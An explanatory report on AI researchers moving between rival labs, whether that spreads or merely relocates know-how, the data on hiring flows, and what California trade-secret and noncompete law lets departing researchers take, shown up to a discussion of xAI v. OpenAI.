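# Researcher Mobility Between Rival AI Labs and the Spread of Know-How

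## What can a researcher carry from one AI lab to another?

Companies that train large AI models compete for a small pool of experienced researchers, who often leave for a direct rival. They take know-how with them, meaning practical knowledge of how to get a result, whether or not anyone has written it down. Much of it concerns training models, and their former employers have never published it. People disagree about whether these moves speed up AI as a whole or only change which company is ahead.

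Noam Shazeer, a prominent recent case, announced in June 2026 that he would leave Google, where he co-led the Gemini models, for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Less than two years earlier, Google had reportedly paid $2.7 billion to bring him back, with a team of his researchers, from Character.AI, the startup he then headed. Dey and Cai (2026), in *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*, also mention that he has been credited with Gemini's success in closing the gap on ChatGPT. He co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models. At OpenAI he was to lead research on architecture, the layout of the network. Huxiu's *AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI，曾为Transformer作者和Gemini负责人* (2026) quotes OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, welcoming Shazeer and praising his work on the Transformer, mixture-of-experts models (in which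 only part of the network runs for any given input) and efficient decoding.

Shazeer published his best-known work on those subjects years before he joined OpenAI, so its staff could already read it. Hiring him adds the unpublished knowledge he gained building Gemini at Google and the skills he has never written down. The law may limit how much of this he can use.

### Two views of the same move

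The diffusion view is that moves like Shazeer's spread know-how and so speed up the whole field. When a researcher leaves Google for another lab, the remaining staff still know how to train Gemini, so both labs can now build on that know-how. The second lab can skip experiments that the first has already run. It may also combine the newcomer's methods with methods of its own that the first lab never had. Economists call it a spillover when one firm's research helps another firm that did not pay for it.

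The reallocation view is that movement only changes which lab has the most capable models. A researcher can work at only one lab at a time, so if Shazeer is as productive at OpenAI as at Google, OpenAI gains about what Google loses. His new colleagues may learn something from him, but if they were close to finding it themselves, they save only a few weeks. A lab that learns what the leader already knows catches up, but the best model in the world is no better than before. There may even be a net loss for a while, since projects stall at the old lab and the newcomer needs time to become useful at the new one.

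Much of the dispute is about how much of a researcher's worth is knowledge that others can copy, and how much is the person's own time and talent. The rest is about what "speeding up the field" means. It could mean an earlier advance at the frontier (the highest capability any lab has reached at a given time), a higher average capability across labs, or more labs at the frontier.

A researcher's move can raise the average capability of AI labs while delaying the next frontier advance. Suppose three labs have models that score 100, 80 and 60 on some test, and a researcher leaves the leader for the lab at 80, a follower (a lab whose best model is behind the frontier). With the newcomer's help, the follower reaches 95. The average rises from 80 to 85, and if 95 is close enough to the top to count, there are now two frontier labs instead of one. The highest score is still 100. If the leader,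 now short of a senior person, finishes its next model two months late, the next frontier advance comes later even though the average has gone up. If instead someone with a good idea leaves the lab at 60 for the leader, which has the computing power to exploit it, the frontier advances sooner and the gap between the labs widens.

The date of the next frontier advance matters if the concern is how soon a dangerous capability will first exist, while the number of labs that have reached that advance matters if the concern is how many companies a regulator would have to watch.

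### Secrets that fit on one line

Some know-how is short enough to carry in memory. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described one kind in 2023 when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how the company had kept its designs from leaking (*Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*). He said that certain architectural innovations make training more efficient, and that Anthropic calls them compute multipliers because they are equivalent to having more compute, or computing power. A compute multiplier of 1.5 means that a training run with the innovation produces as good a model as a run without it that uses 1.5 times the compute.

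Multipliers compound if they do not interfere with one another, so three multipliers of 1.2 combine to 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2, or about 1.73. In the same interview, Amodei accepted $100 million as the rough order of magnitude for training a leading model at the time. If cost rises in step with compute, a rival without any of the three improvements would have to spend about $173 million to match a model that cost $100 million. These figures are only illustrative, because Amodei did not give the sizes of Anthropic's actual multipliers.

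Patel then asked whether the secrets of training such a model are like the blueprint of a nuclear weapon, which a spy could steal, or more like the hands-on skill of a biology laboratory. Amodei replied that some are "like a one line equation" and others are more complicated. He added that Anthropic limited knowledge of each multiplier to the people who needed it.

One of Shazeer's own inventions is a good public example of the one-line kind. Each layer of a Transformer contains a feed-forward block. In the conventional version the block multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers, applies a simple function to the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Shazeer replaced the first of these multiplications and the function after it with a product of two branches. The variant known as SwiGLU is:

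$$\mathrm{FFN}_{\mathrm{SwiGLU}}(x) = (\mathrm{Swish}(xW) \otimes xV)\,W_2$$

Here *x* is the input, *W*, *V* and *W*₂ are the matrices that training adjusts, and ⊗ means multiplication entry by entry. Swish is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. The branch with Swish acts as a gate that scales each entry of the other branch. A third matrix would make the block larger and the comparison unfair, so Shazeer cut the hidden layer to two thirds of its original width, which keeps the total number of matrix entries the same as with two matrices at full width.

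SwiGLU, a gated feed-forward block, performed better than the conventional one. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) recounts that Google's PaLM, Meta's LLaMA and Alibaba's Qwen all adopted it. Google had published the formula, so nobody had to leave the company for its rivals to use it. If Google had kept the formula secret, one departing engineer could have explained it to a competitor in a sentence.

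The engineer would not have needed to understand the formula either, because a copied formula can still work when nobody can explain it. According to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), the theoretical reasons for the success of these variants are still poorly understood, and Shazeer's own paper attributed it to "divine benevolence". Settings can also be copied without being understood. The learning rate (how far each training step adjusts the model), the schedule on which it falls, and the proportions of code, books and web text in the training data would all fit on one page, including any values that a lab found by trial and cannot explain.

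### Know-how that resists writing down

Amodei's "more complicated" secrets are harder to describe. Patel's question had included the word "tacit", which comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down and is learned mainly by working with people who have it. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, began from the observation that we know things we cannot tell. A cyclist knows how to stay upright but may have no idea, or the wrong idea, of how it is done. A teacher's instructions help, but they always leave a gap that the learner has to close by effort and discovery. Polanyi found the same in medicine, where textbook lists of each disease's symptoms are useless to students until they have learned to apply them at the bedside.

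The sociologist Harry Collins found a way to observe this. In 1970, he was looking for a master's thesis topic in the laboratories of the University of Essex and chose a group that was trying to reproduce a new type of laser (Physics Today, *Q&A*, 2021). *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) extended the study to seven British laboratories and five in North America. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the device, the transversely excited atmospheric-pressure (TEA) laser, early in 1970. It was neither large nor expensive, with equipment costing between £500 and £2,000. Anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

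Much was soon published about the laser, but nobody Collins spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone. Several had tried, and even preprints and internal reports had not been enough. One group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a laser that worked elsewhere, but it did not work, and they gave up without finding out why.

The laboratories that succeeded in building the laser had been in touch with people who had already built one. Collins mapped twelve links through which the know-how travelled. Four involved a person moving for an extended stay, and the rest were visits and telephone calls. Collins also heard of two attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

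Some of the trouble was deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove that its authors did the thing and never enough to let anyone else do it. But the builders also did not know which details mattered, so they could not have written them all down if they had wanted to. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, later sorted out the reasons why knowledge may pass only in person:

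- The expert conceals a trick, or a journal has no room for it.
- Expert and learner attend to different variables, so one does not think to mention what the other does not think to ask.
- Pointing or demonstrating conveys something that words and diagrams do not.
- The expert does something important without noticing it, and the learner picks up the habit.
- The skill is one that nobody can put into words, such as forming sentences in one's native language.

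A concealed trick can be explained in one line, so a researcher who is willing to share it can do so on the first day at a new lab. The other kinds of know-how take time working side by side.

Collins's case in the 2001 paper shows how much time it can take to pass on a skill in person. A Moscow group had reported for about twenty years that sapphire crystals ring for an extraordinarily long time when struck, but Western laboratories could not reproduce the measurement. In 1998 physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist then worked for a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced the result. The Russian physicist returned the following summer, and after another week they succeeded. A member of the Glasgow team later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. This is about the closest example in this literature to a researcher taking a skill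 to a new employer.

Tacit skill may matter less in AI than it did in laser building. Unlike a hand-made electrode, code can be copied exactly, so more of an AI lab's know-how is already written down than a laser builder's was. Collins also warned that his laser builders were untypical, since he had chosen a new, experimental field where tacit skill would be easy to see. On the other hand, trial and error was cheap for the laser builders and is very expensive at the frontier of AI. The British laboratories also at least let one another look around. Because rival AI companies have much less reason to do that, they presumably rely more on hiring to gain the kind of know-how that laboratories got through visits in 1971.

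Baviskar, Wu and colleagues (2025) call frontier AI knowledge "highly tacit and fast-moving" in *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI*. They assume this rather than show it, and the article they cite for it was published in 2015, two years before the Transformer.

### Dead ends, diagnosis, judgment and contacts

Researchers can carry knowledge of failed experiments almost as easily as a formula. If a lab spends three months testing a number format that needs less computing power, and finds that small models train well in it but large ones break down, someone who was there can save the next lab those three months with one remark, and fifty such remarks would fit on a page.

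The TEA laser is a real example of what laboratories can lose when a remark goes unsaid. The laboratory that designed one version gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found the machining impossible. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both sets worked perfectly well. Collins estimated the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000.

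News of a dead end can also be wrong. The inventors of the TEA laser went ahead despite written and spoken assurances that the principle could not work. A newcomer who tells colleagues "we tried that" may spare them three months of wasted work, or may talk them out of a good idea that failed at the old lab because of a bug or a model that was too small.

Skill at diagnosing a large training run is much harder to hand over. If the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its data, suddenly jumps halfway through a run on thousands of chips, the cause might be a bad batch of data, a learning rate that is too high, a calculation that has overflowed or a faulty chip. Someone has to decide whether to wait, restart from an earlier saved copy or stop, while the hardware costs money every hour. The possible causes fit on a page, but that list has the same weakness as Polanyi's list of symptoms,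 because the skill lies in recognizing which cause best explains a particular jump.

A member of the Canadian laser laboratory described a similar moment to Collins. He had realised that another laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, a property that everyone at the time thought insignificant, and he said he could see this only because of previous experience. The comparison with AI labs is an analogy. A modern training run leaves far better records than a laser did in 1971, which narrows the search, but someone must still know what to look for in them.

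Judgment about which ideas will scale, or keep working as models grow, is an unusual case because the conclusion is easy to state but hard to believe. Amodei told Patel how he developed his. In his first AI job, at the Chinese company Baidu, he was asked to build the best speech recognition system he could. He tried more layers, longer training and more data, and saw very consistent patterns. At first he assumed they were specific to speech. Then, shortly before OpenAI began, he met Ilya Sutskever, one of its future founders, who told him, "The models, they just want to learn." Between 2014 and 2017, Amodei saw the same pattern in one area after another, including the video game Dota and robotics.

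Sutskever's sentence would take up little of a page. Many people knew of the early results, as Patel pointed out, but few drew the same conclusion as Amodei and Sutskever, and Amodei could not really explain why. The two had a conviction strong enough to act on, and a person can pass that on too. After a few days in Moscow, the Glasgow physicists were sure that the Russian sapphire results were genuine, although they had not witnessed any of them, and they stayed sure through months of failure. Another physicist told Collins much the same about a notoriously difficult laser: "Once you know it will go you can do it." A researcher from the leading lab who tells a lab that is behind to "keep going, this works at scale" may save it a year of doubt without giving away a formula.

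Such judgment is often wrong. In 2020 Amodei wondered whether further scaling was the best approach or whether it was time to add other training objectives, but scaling alone kept working for longer than he had expected. He estimates that being right about a tenth of such things is enough to stand out.

Finally, a researcher knows who knows what. When chips in a new cluster keep losing contact with one another, it helps to remember which former colleague solved that problem last time, and to be able to call or recruit them. A list of names is little help without an existing relationship. Almost all of Collins's twelve links rested on some earlier tie. Six followed earlier exchanges of other information, and one existed because a researcher had been best man at the wedding of someone at the other laboratory. When Collins told British laboratories who else was working on the same problem, none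 of them got in touch.

Baviskar and colleagues treat such networks as one of three ways that graduates trained by leading AI scientists help the firms that hire them. The graduates also bring knowledge and improve the firms' own routines. Total factor productivity, the output a firm gets from given amounts of labour and capital, rose by 8 to 13 percent at firms that hired them. But the hires came from universities and the firms were in many industries, so the figure is a poor guide to what one frontier lab gains by hiring from another.

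### Why the knowledge loses value

A secret helps the new lab only until the lab would have learned it anyway. If a follower would have found a compute multiplier on its own in six months, hiring someone who knows it brings that improvement forward by six months at most. The wait can be short even under strict secrecy. The Canadian laser work was classified for two years, yet a British and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind with the more advanced of the two designs. But rediscovery isn't guaranteed, since neither laboratory seems to have thought of the simpler design.

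Know-how also turns into common knowledge. Collins describes several ways this happens. Experts and learners may talk until the hidden detail is obvious to both, or scientists may explain what experts had been doing without noticing. People may also pick up a skill from one another without putting it into words, or someone may package the procedure so that users no longer need the skill. In AI the package is often a software library that already contains the right formula, as with SwiGLU, which no lab would pay to learn today.

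Amodei also had a secret that later became widely known. Around the time of the Transformer paper, he wrote a document on what he called the "big blob of compute", which listed the few things he thought mattered in training, and he showed it to only a few people. He still had not published it by 2023, when he told Patel that nobody would learn anything new from it anymore.

A change of method can make know-how lose its value faster than a leak can. Before the Transformer, many language systems used recurrent networks, which read text one step at a time and, in Amodei's account, couldn't draw on anything too far back. An expert at tuning those networks in 2017 had far less to offer a rival a few years later. The main items on Amodei's list still mattered after the change: model size, compute, the quantity and quality of data, and what the model is trained to do. Knowledge of settings tied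 to one architecture probably goes out of date first, and habits of judgment go out of date last.

So Shazeer's knowledge of how Gemini works is most valuable to OpenAI in his first months there, while Google still trains its models roughly as he remembers. His ability to invent techniques like SwiGLU will last longer, and Google could not retain it when he left.

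## How much do researchers move between rival labs?

Shazeer was one of dozens of well-known researchers who changed labs in 2025 and 2026. Reporters documented where and when they moved, but nobody has a reliable count of moves by less famous researchers.

### A founding team breaks up

In February 2025, Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched a rival, Thinking Machines Lab. That July it raised about $2 billion. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*, call this the largest seed round (a start-up's first big fundraising) in Silicon Valley history.

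The founding team soon began to leave. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder, joined Meta in October for a reported $1.5 billion over six years (The Next Web, 2026). In January 2026, OpenAI rehired co-founders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, along with Sam Schoenholz, another early member of the start-up. Joshua Gross, who had built the start-up's main product, went to Meta in March. In July, a fourth co-founder, Lilian Weng, stepped down, saying her health could not sustain the workload. A day later, OpenAI confirmed that she was returning, according to The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health*. Her new job is to use AI models to build better ones.

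Three of these four co-founders soon moved again. Metz left OpenAI for Meta in August 2026, according to Fried's *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (2026), and Zoph joined Google DeepMind, Google's AI division, the same month. In September, Albergotti's *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (2026) reported that Tulloch had waited to leave until Meta launched its new models.

Zoph, Metz, Schoenholz and Weng all returned to OpenAI from Thinking Machines. They could tell OpenAI what Thinking Machines had tried, but they had presumably learned much of what they knew about training large models at OpenAI. Someone who returns after a year or two probably brings less new know-how than an outsider would, but already knows the people and the code, so needs less time to become useful.

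### Moves among the largest labs

Two days after Shazeer announced he was leaving Google, his colleague John Jumper said he would join Anthropic. Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. In *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts*, Kahn (2026) blames the two departures for a fall of more than 5 percent in Google's share price the following Monday. He also links Jumper's hiring to Anthropic's plans to do more in biology. If Kahn is right, Jumper may contribute more to a new line of research at Anthropic than to training its general models.

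Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had joined Anthropic a month earlier, on May 19. Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026) reports that he joined the pre-training team, which runs the large-scale training that gives the Claude models their core knowledge. Karpathy said in his announcement that he was excited to "get back to R&D" (Quartz, 2026). Between his second spell at OpenAI and joining Anthropic, he had started an education company (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Founding Member Andrej Karpathy Takes Role at Anthropic*, 2026), so his knowledge of OpenAI's methods was older than Shazeer's knowledge of Google's.

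Zoph has held five jobs at three companies. The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google* traces the route:

- He spent six years at Google Brain, a research group that Google merged with DeepMind in 2023.
- At OpenAI he rose to vice president of research. Kahn adds that he worked on post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable assistant.
- He left in 2024 to co-found Thinking Machines, where he was chief technology officer.
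- He returned to OpenAI in January 2026 and had left again by late June.
- On August 26, 2026, he announced that he was joining Google DeepMind as vice president of research, as Reuters' *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google* (2026) confirms.

Zoph's second stint at OpenAI lasted about five months, and Kahn describes his job there as head of enterprise sales. Zoph may therefore have learned much less about OpenAI's latest training methods than one would expect from his title at Google DeepMind.

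### What form a move takes

A researcher who moves alone has to pass on any tacit knowledge to colleagues with different habits, as the Russian physicist did in Glasgow, but a group that moves together keeps any tacit knowledge its members share and can carry on working as before. Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai have moved together twice. They worked together at Google DeepMind, set up OpenAI's Zurich office in late 2024, and left for Meta in June 2025, according to OODA Loop's *Meta Poaches Three OpenAI Researchers*. Beyer confirmed the move to Meta and said he would stay in Zurich, The Decoder reported. The three researchers' joint work includes the Vision Transformer, which applies Shazeer and his co-authors' network design to images.

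Meta was then recruiting heavily for a new "superintelligence" group. The same week, Reuters (2025) cited a report that four more OpenAI researchers had agreed to join: Shengjia Zhao, Jiahui Yu, Shuchao Bi and Hongyu Ren. Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

Other researchers leave to start a company, as Murati did. David Silver, one of DeepMind's earliest employees, founded Ineffable Intelligence. In August 2026, Jeff Dean, who had been at Google since 1999 and co-led Gemini, left to start Discovery Loop. Three senior colleagues, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, went with him (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, 2026). Google's parent company, Alphabet, invested in the venture (The Week, *Google*, 2026), so these new companies are not always hostile to the founder's former employer.

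Leaving to start a company fits the diffusion view better than most moves do, because it adds a place where people can use the know-how while the old lab keeps the rest of its staff. But know-how about very large training runs is of little use without the chips for them. Kahn and Goldman suggest that young labs may struggle to get enough chips, and that this may be one reason people leave.

The last form of move is a deal in which a large company pays to license a start-up's technology and hires its leaders, without buying the company. Google brought back Shazeer and his co-founder, Daniel de Freitas, from Character.AI this way in 2024. It reportedly paid $2.7 billion, formally for the licence. The large company gets the people who built the start-up and the right to use what they have written down, and the start-up continues without them.

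Some deals come close to this. Bloomberg's *Meta Hires Former Google Execs Behind AI Startup Dreamer* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Meta hired the founders and team of Dreamer, a start-up that helped people create AI agents, in a deal that would repay Dreamer's investors. In June the chipmaker Nvidia took on the team behind Essential AI. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) treats the Nvidia deal as ordinary consolidation among start-ups and counts only Shazeer's and Jumper's moves as true defections between labs. Such deals fit the reallocation view, since a possible competitor loses its team to an already large company.

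### Why there is no firm count

The best-documented figure for departures covers only the founding team of Thinking Machines. Using LinkedIn profiles and four sources, Business Insider (2026) found that 13 of the 42 founding members, or 31 percent, had left by May 2026, little more than a year after the launch. Many of them left around their first anniversary, when start-up employees typically receive their first shares, so 31 percent is not a reliable yearly rate. The figure also leaves out later hires. One person familiar with the company told Business Insider that its staff had more than quadrupled over the same period, to over 150, so most of the people there in May had joined after the launch.

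Meta lost a larger share of the group that wrote its 2023 paper on Llama, its best-known family of language models. By May 2025, only three of the paper's 14 authors still worked there, according to Business Insider. Two of the others, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, had co-founded Mistral, a rival in Paris. Rivals try hardest to hire people who have written a landmark paper, so other Meta researchers probably left less often.

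Some figures are only totals, which can't be converted into rates without knowing how many people could have left and over what period. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reports that more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI, but that count includes all employees, not just AI researchers. The Information counted more than 50 recent departures from SpaceX's AI arm, and Meta and Thinking Machines were among the companies that hired people who left.

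Keenable's *57 researchers changed frontier labs since 2025* (2026) attempts to count moves across the field. A program collected public reports from January 2025 to September 2, 2026, and listed 57 moves among 13 labs, including 11 moves in June 2025. Nobody checked the result, and Keenable warns that it may contain errors, so the list is useful mainly for finding names to look up.

Anyone making a more careful count would still have to decide which companies are frontier labs and how to count indirect or repeated moves. Keenable's list includes new start-ups and other companies that some people would leave out. Karpathy went from OpenAI to Anthropic by way of his own company. Ethan Knight left Elon Musk's xAI for Meta in the summer of 2025 and was at OpenAI within a month, The Decoder (2025) reported. Keenable counts two moves each for Knight and Zoph, so its 57 moves involved fewer than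 57 researchers, despite the title.

The biggest problem with counting moves is that most never make the news. The roughly 50 exits from SpaceX's AI arm alone nearly equal Keenable's total for 13 labs over 20 months, although some of those people may not have joined a rival. The public record covers senior people well but hardly covers junior engineers, who can also know secrets that fit in one line.

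### Li and colleagues on 535 million employment records

Researchers can measure movement far better among AI workers in general than among those at frontier labs. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used about 535 million employment records from 58 countries to study the years 2010 to 2022. They classed a job as AI-related if its title or description contained any of 213 terms. They recorded a move from one company to another whenever someone left an AI-related job at the first to join the second. They built separate networks of these moves for the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia, and did the same for all other workers.

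AI hiring became more concentrated between 2010 and 2022. Among companies that hired at least one AI worker from another company in a given year, the top tenth made 55.8 percent of these hires in 2010 and 73.0 percent in 2022. Hiring of other workers was still more concentrated, with the top tenth's share staying near 83 percent.

Part of the rise in concentration may simply reflect the growth in AI hiring, which raised the maximum share the top companies could have. If 100 companies make 200 hires and each makes at least one, the lower 90 must account for at least 90 hires, so the top ten can have at most 55 percent. If the same companies make 2,000 hires, the limit is 95.5 percent.

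Li and colleagues also found that past hiring helped companies attract new workers. In their model, an American company with twice as many past AI hires as another would attract about 2.06 times as many new ones. In Southeast Asia, the figure works out to 2.36. For other workers, it was slightly below two in all three markets.

Even so, the companies at the centre of the network changed often. To find them, Li and colleagues used PageRank, a method first developed to rank web pages, which gives a company a high score if it hires from companies that themselves score highly. They called the top tenth the core and checked how much of it was still there a year later:

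| Market | Core companies still in the core a year later, AI workers | The same, other workers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72.6% | 90.5% |
| Europe | 66.9% | 91.0% |
| Southeast Asia | 32.0% | 79.8% |

More than a quarter of the American core therefore dropped out in an average year. Some of this turnover may be chance, because AI moves are much rarer than other moves and a few hires can change a company's rank.

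Finally, the study found that when a company's network position improved by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between companies), its value the following year was about 2.3 percent higher. This accounts for the company's assets, its cash and the size of its AI and non-AI workforces. The link with earnings was weaker and could be due to chance. In a second test, companies whose position had jumped sharply were worth about 10 percent more over the following years than similar companies whose position had not.

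These results are associations and do not establish that hiring from central companies raises a company's value. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, a company with a promising new product may attract good researchers and investors at the same time. They also did not measure whether the new staff passed on any knowledge. Because position in the network is a ranking, one company can rise only if others fall. The 2.3 percent could therefore be a gain for the companies that hire well at the expense of those they hire from, as the reallocation view predicts. The study does not show whether more movement overall would make companies as a group more valuable.

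The data also leave out most of the moves in this section. They stop in 2022, partly because records of job changes become less complete after that. They cover only publicly traded companies, so they exclude OpenAI and Anthropic, which were both privately owned at the time. A move from Google Brain to DeepMind would not count either, because both belonged to Alphabet. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta led the American ranking in 2022, but JPMorgan Chase, Walmart and General Motors were also in the top ten. An AI specialist at a bank or carmaker may know a lot that is useful to a rival, but probably does not know how to train a frontier model.

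## What does the law let a departing researcher take?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, where state law voids noncompetes, contract terms that bar a worker from joining or founding a competitor for a set time after leaving. A researcher can therefore resign from one lab and immediately join a direct rival. The researcher may not take files, and some of what they remember also legally belongs to the old employer. But a company rarely finds out that a rival has used a secret someone remembered, let alone proves it.

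### California's ban on noncompetes

Section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code, a rule dating from 1872, voids any contract to the extent that it restrains someone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business. The main exceptions cover people who sell a business or leave a partnership, so a founder who sells a start-up to a large lab can make a binding promise not to compete. The sale exception less clearly covers a deal in which the lab only licenses the start-up's technology and hires its leaders.

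For a while, federal courts read a further exception into the rule for restraints that closed off only a small part of a market. The California Supreme Court rejected it in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008). Raymond Edwards, a tax manager at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, had agreed not to do the same kind of work for his recent clients for 18 months after leaving, and not to solicit clients of his office for a year. He remained free to work for everyone else, but the court held both terms void because only the legislature could add exceptions. By the same reasoning, an AI lab in California cannot make a departing researcher promise even to stay away from language models for six months.

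Employers could still try to get around the rule with a contract signed in another state. Two laws that took effect in January 2024 address this. SB 699 makes a void noncompete unenforceable wherever and whenever the worker signed it, and lets the worker sue an employer who tries to enforce it. AB 1076 writes the *Edwards* decision into the code, makes it unlawful to put a void noncompete in an employment contract, and gave employers until February 14, 2024, to tell affected staff that their noncompetes were void. A researcher who signed a noncompete in Seattle can therefore invoke California law when joining a lab in San Francisco. A Washington court might not defer to California law, though, and could order the researcher not to start the job.

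A noncompete can also deter workers from leaving even when it is void. Evan Starr, an economist who reviewed the evidence in 2023, cites a survey in which 29.3 percent of California firms used noncompetes with all their workers. In another study he describes, workers cited a noncompete as a reason for turning down a competitor's offer about as often in states that do not enforce noncompetes as in states that do. Those findings cover workers of every kind, and the effect is probably weaker at frontier labs, because a researcher with an offer worth millions of dollars can pay a lawyer to explain section 16600.

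### What a leaver still owes

Trade secret law applies whether or not the researcher has signed anything. California's statute and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act protect information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A person misappropriates a trade secret by acquiring it through improper means, or by disclosing or using it without the owner's consent.

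An unpublished compute multiplier fits the definition of a trade secret well, especially at a lab that limits who knows about it, as Amodei said Anthropic does. SwiGLU would have qualified until Google published it. Negative results can qualify too. The official commentary on the model act that California adopted gives the example of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work. So a researcher who tells colleagues at a new lab that a number format fails in large models may be giving away the old lab's trade secret.

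In principle, the law protects a lab's secrets even if a departing researcher wrote nothing down. In *Morlife v. Perry* (1997), a California appeals court said that customer information stays protected when a former employee carries it in memory. General skill, however, belongs to the worker. The ability to read the records of a failing training run is surely skill, and the exact learning-rate schedule of an unreleased model is probably a secret. A conviction that some method will keep working at larger scale could be either, depending on how much of it comes from the old lab's private results.

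Most researchers also sign a confidentiality agreement, which can cover sensitive information that is not valuable enough to be a trade secret. Courts limit what these agreements can cover. In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeals court refused to enforce a quantitative trader's agreement because it was in effect a noncompete. It defined confidential information so broadly that he could hardly have worked in his field again.

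Invention assignment, usually part of the same document, gives the employer ownership of what a researcher invents on the job. California exempts inventions that people make entirely in their own time and without the employer's equipment or secrets, but not if they relate to the employer's business, so the exemption covers little for someone at an AI lab. But in *Whitewater West v. Alleshouse* (2020), a federal appeals court held that California law voided a contract claiming inventions a designer made after leaving his employer. If Shazeer thinks of a successor to SwiGLU in his first month at OpenAI, Google has no claim to it unless he had already conceived it at Google or built it on Google's secrets.

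### Knowledge held in the head

In some states a company can stop a former employee from taking a new job without showing that anyone has misused a secret, by arguing that the work is so similar to the old job that the person will inevitably draw on what they know. The best-known case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), in which a federal appeals court in Chicago upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo manager out of his new job at Quaker Oats for about five months. Google could make this argument strongly about Shazeer, since it is hard to see how he could lead research on network design at OpenAI without thinking of what worked in Gemini.

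California courts do not accept the inevitable disclosure argument. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a sales executive had left one lock maker for another, and both companies sold to the same large retailer. The appeals court refused to presume that he would disclose his old employer's secrets. IPWatchdog's *When Trade Secret Claims Become Non-Competes by Another Name* (2026) explains that an order based on inevitable disclosure restricts employment, so it would give the company a noncompete that section 16600 does not allow. The federal act similarly bars judges from placing conditions on someone's new job merely because of what that person knows.

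Companies have tried to bring the doctrine back in other forms. In *FormFactor v. Micro-Probe* (2012), the plaintiff hired a clinical psychologist, who testified that a former vice president could not help using what he had learned. The judge excluded the testimony as irrelevant. Suing on suspicion can be expensive. FLIR Systems, a maker of thermal cameras, sued two former officers because they planned to compete with it, and had to pay more than $1.6 million towards their legal fees.

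California courts do act when a departing employee has copied something. In a 2024 case that IPWatchdog describes, an employee put files in a folder called "Good Stuff", uploaded it to his new employer's computer and wiped his old laptop. A jury found both him and the new employer liable.

The old employer could find traces of what a departing researcher did on its machines. A remark at the new lab's whiteboard leaves no trace, and outsiders can't see whether it improves the lab's next model. Tishler (2026), in *XAI V. OpenAI*, points out that the theft of a customer list soon becomes apparent from which customers the rival calls, but linking one stolen method to one capability of a finished model may be nearly impossible. Plaintiffs can look for a sudden jump in a rival's performance, but a jump has many possible causes.

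California law gives a lab useful protection for its code and documents, but much less for know-how in a researcher's memory. Researchers can take tacit knowledge freely because it is mostly skill. A lab can also do little to stop a departing researcher from taking a secret that fits in one line, even though the lab owns it.

### xAI v. OpenAI

In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives left xAI, nearly all for OpenAI. That September xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that it had arranged the departures to obtain source code and other secrets behind Grok, xAI's chatbot. OpenAI's lawyers, Munger, Tolles & Olson (2025), replied that xAI relied on inevitable disclosure and never alleged that OpenAI had received or used a secret.

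xAI's accusations against the eight people varied widely. Judge Rita Lin reviewed them in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026), which gave her tentative views. xAI alleged that one engineer, Xuechen Li, downloaded its source code while OpenAI was recruiting him, and that another, Jimmy Fraiture, copied source code to his own device the day after he accepted OpenAI's offer. It accused two other people of sharing inside information with an unnamed third party, one of trying and failing to get into its files, and a finance executive of reacting with hostility when asked to sign a certification on leaving. xAI described no specific act by the remaining two.

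To hold OpenAI liable, xAI had to show that OpenAI had obtained or used the secrets or had encouraged someone to take them, or that an employee had used them in their work for OpenAI. Li never worked there, so he could not have used them on the job. Fraiture did, but he had allegedly copied the code about a month before he started, and xAI offered no facts suggesting he used it afterwards. Lin thought that if copying alone were enough, every employer would be at risk from new hires who had secretly taken files from their last job.

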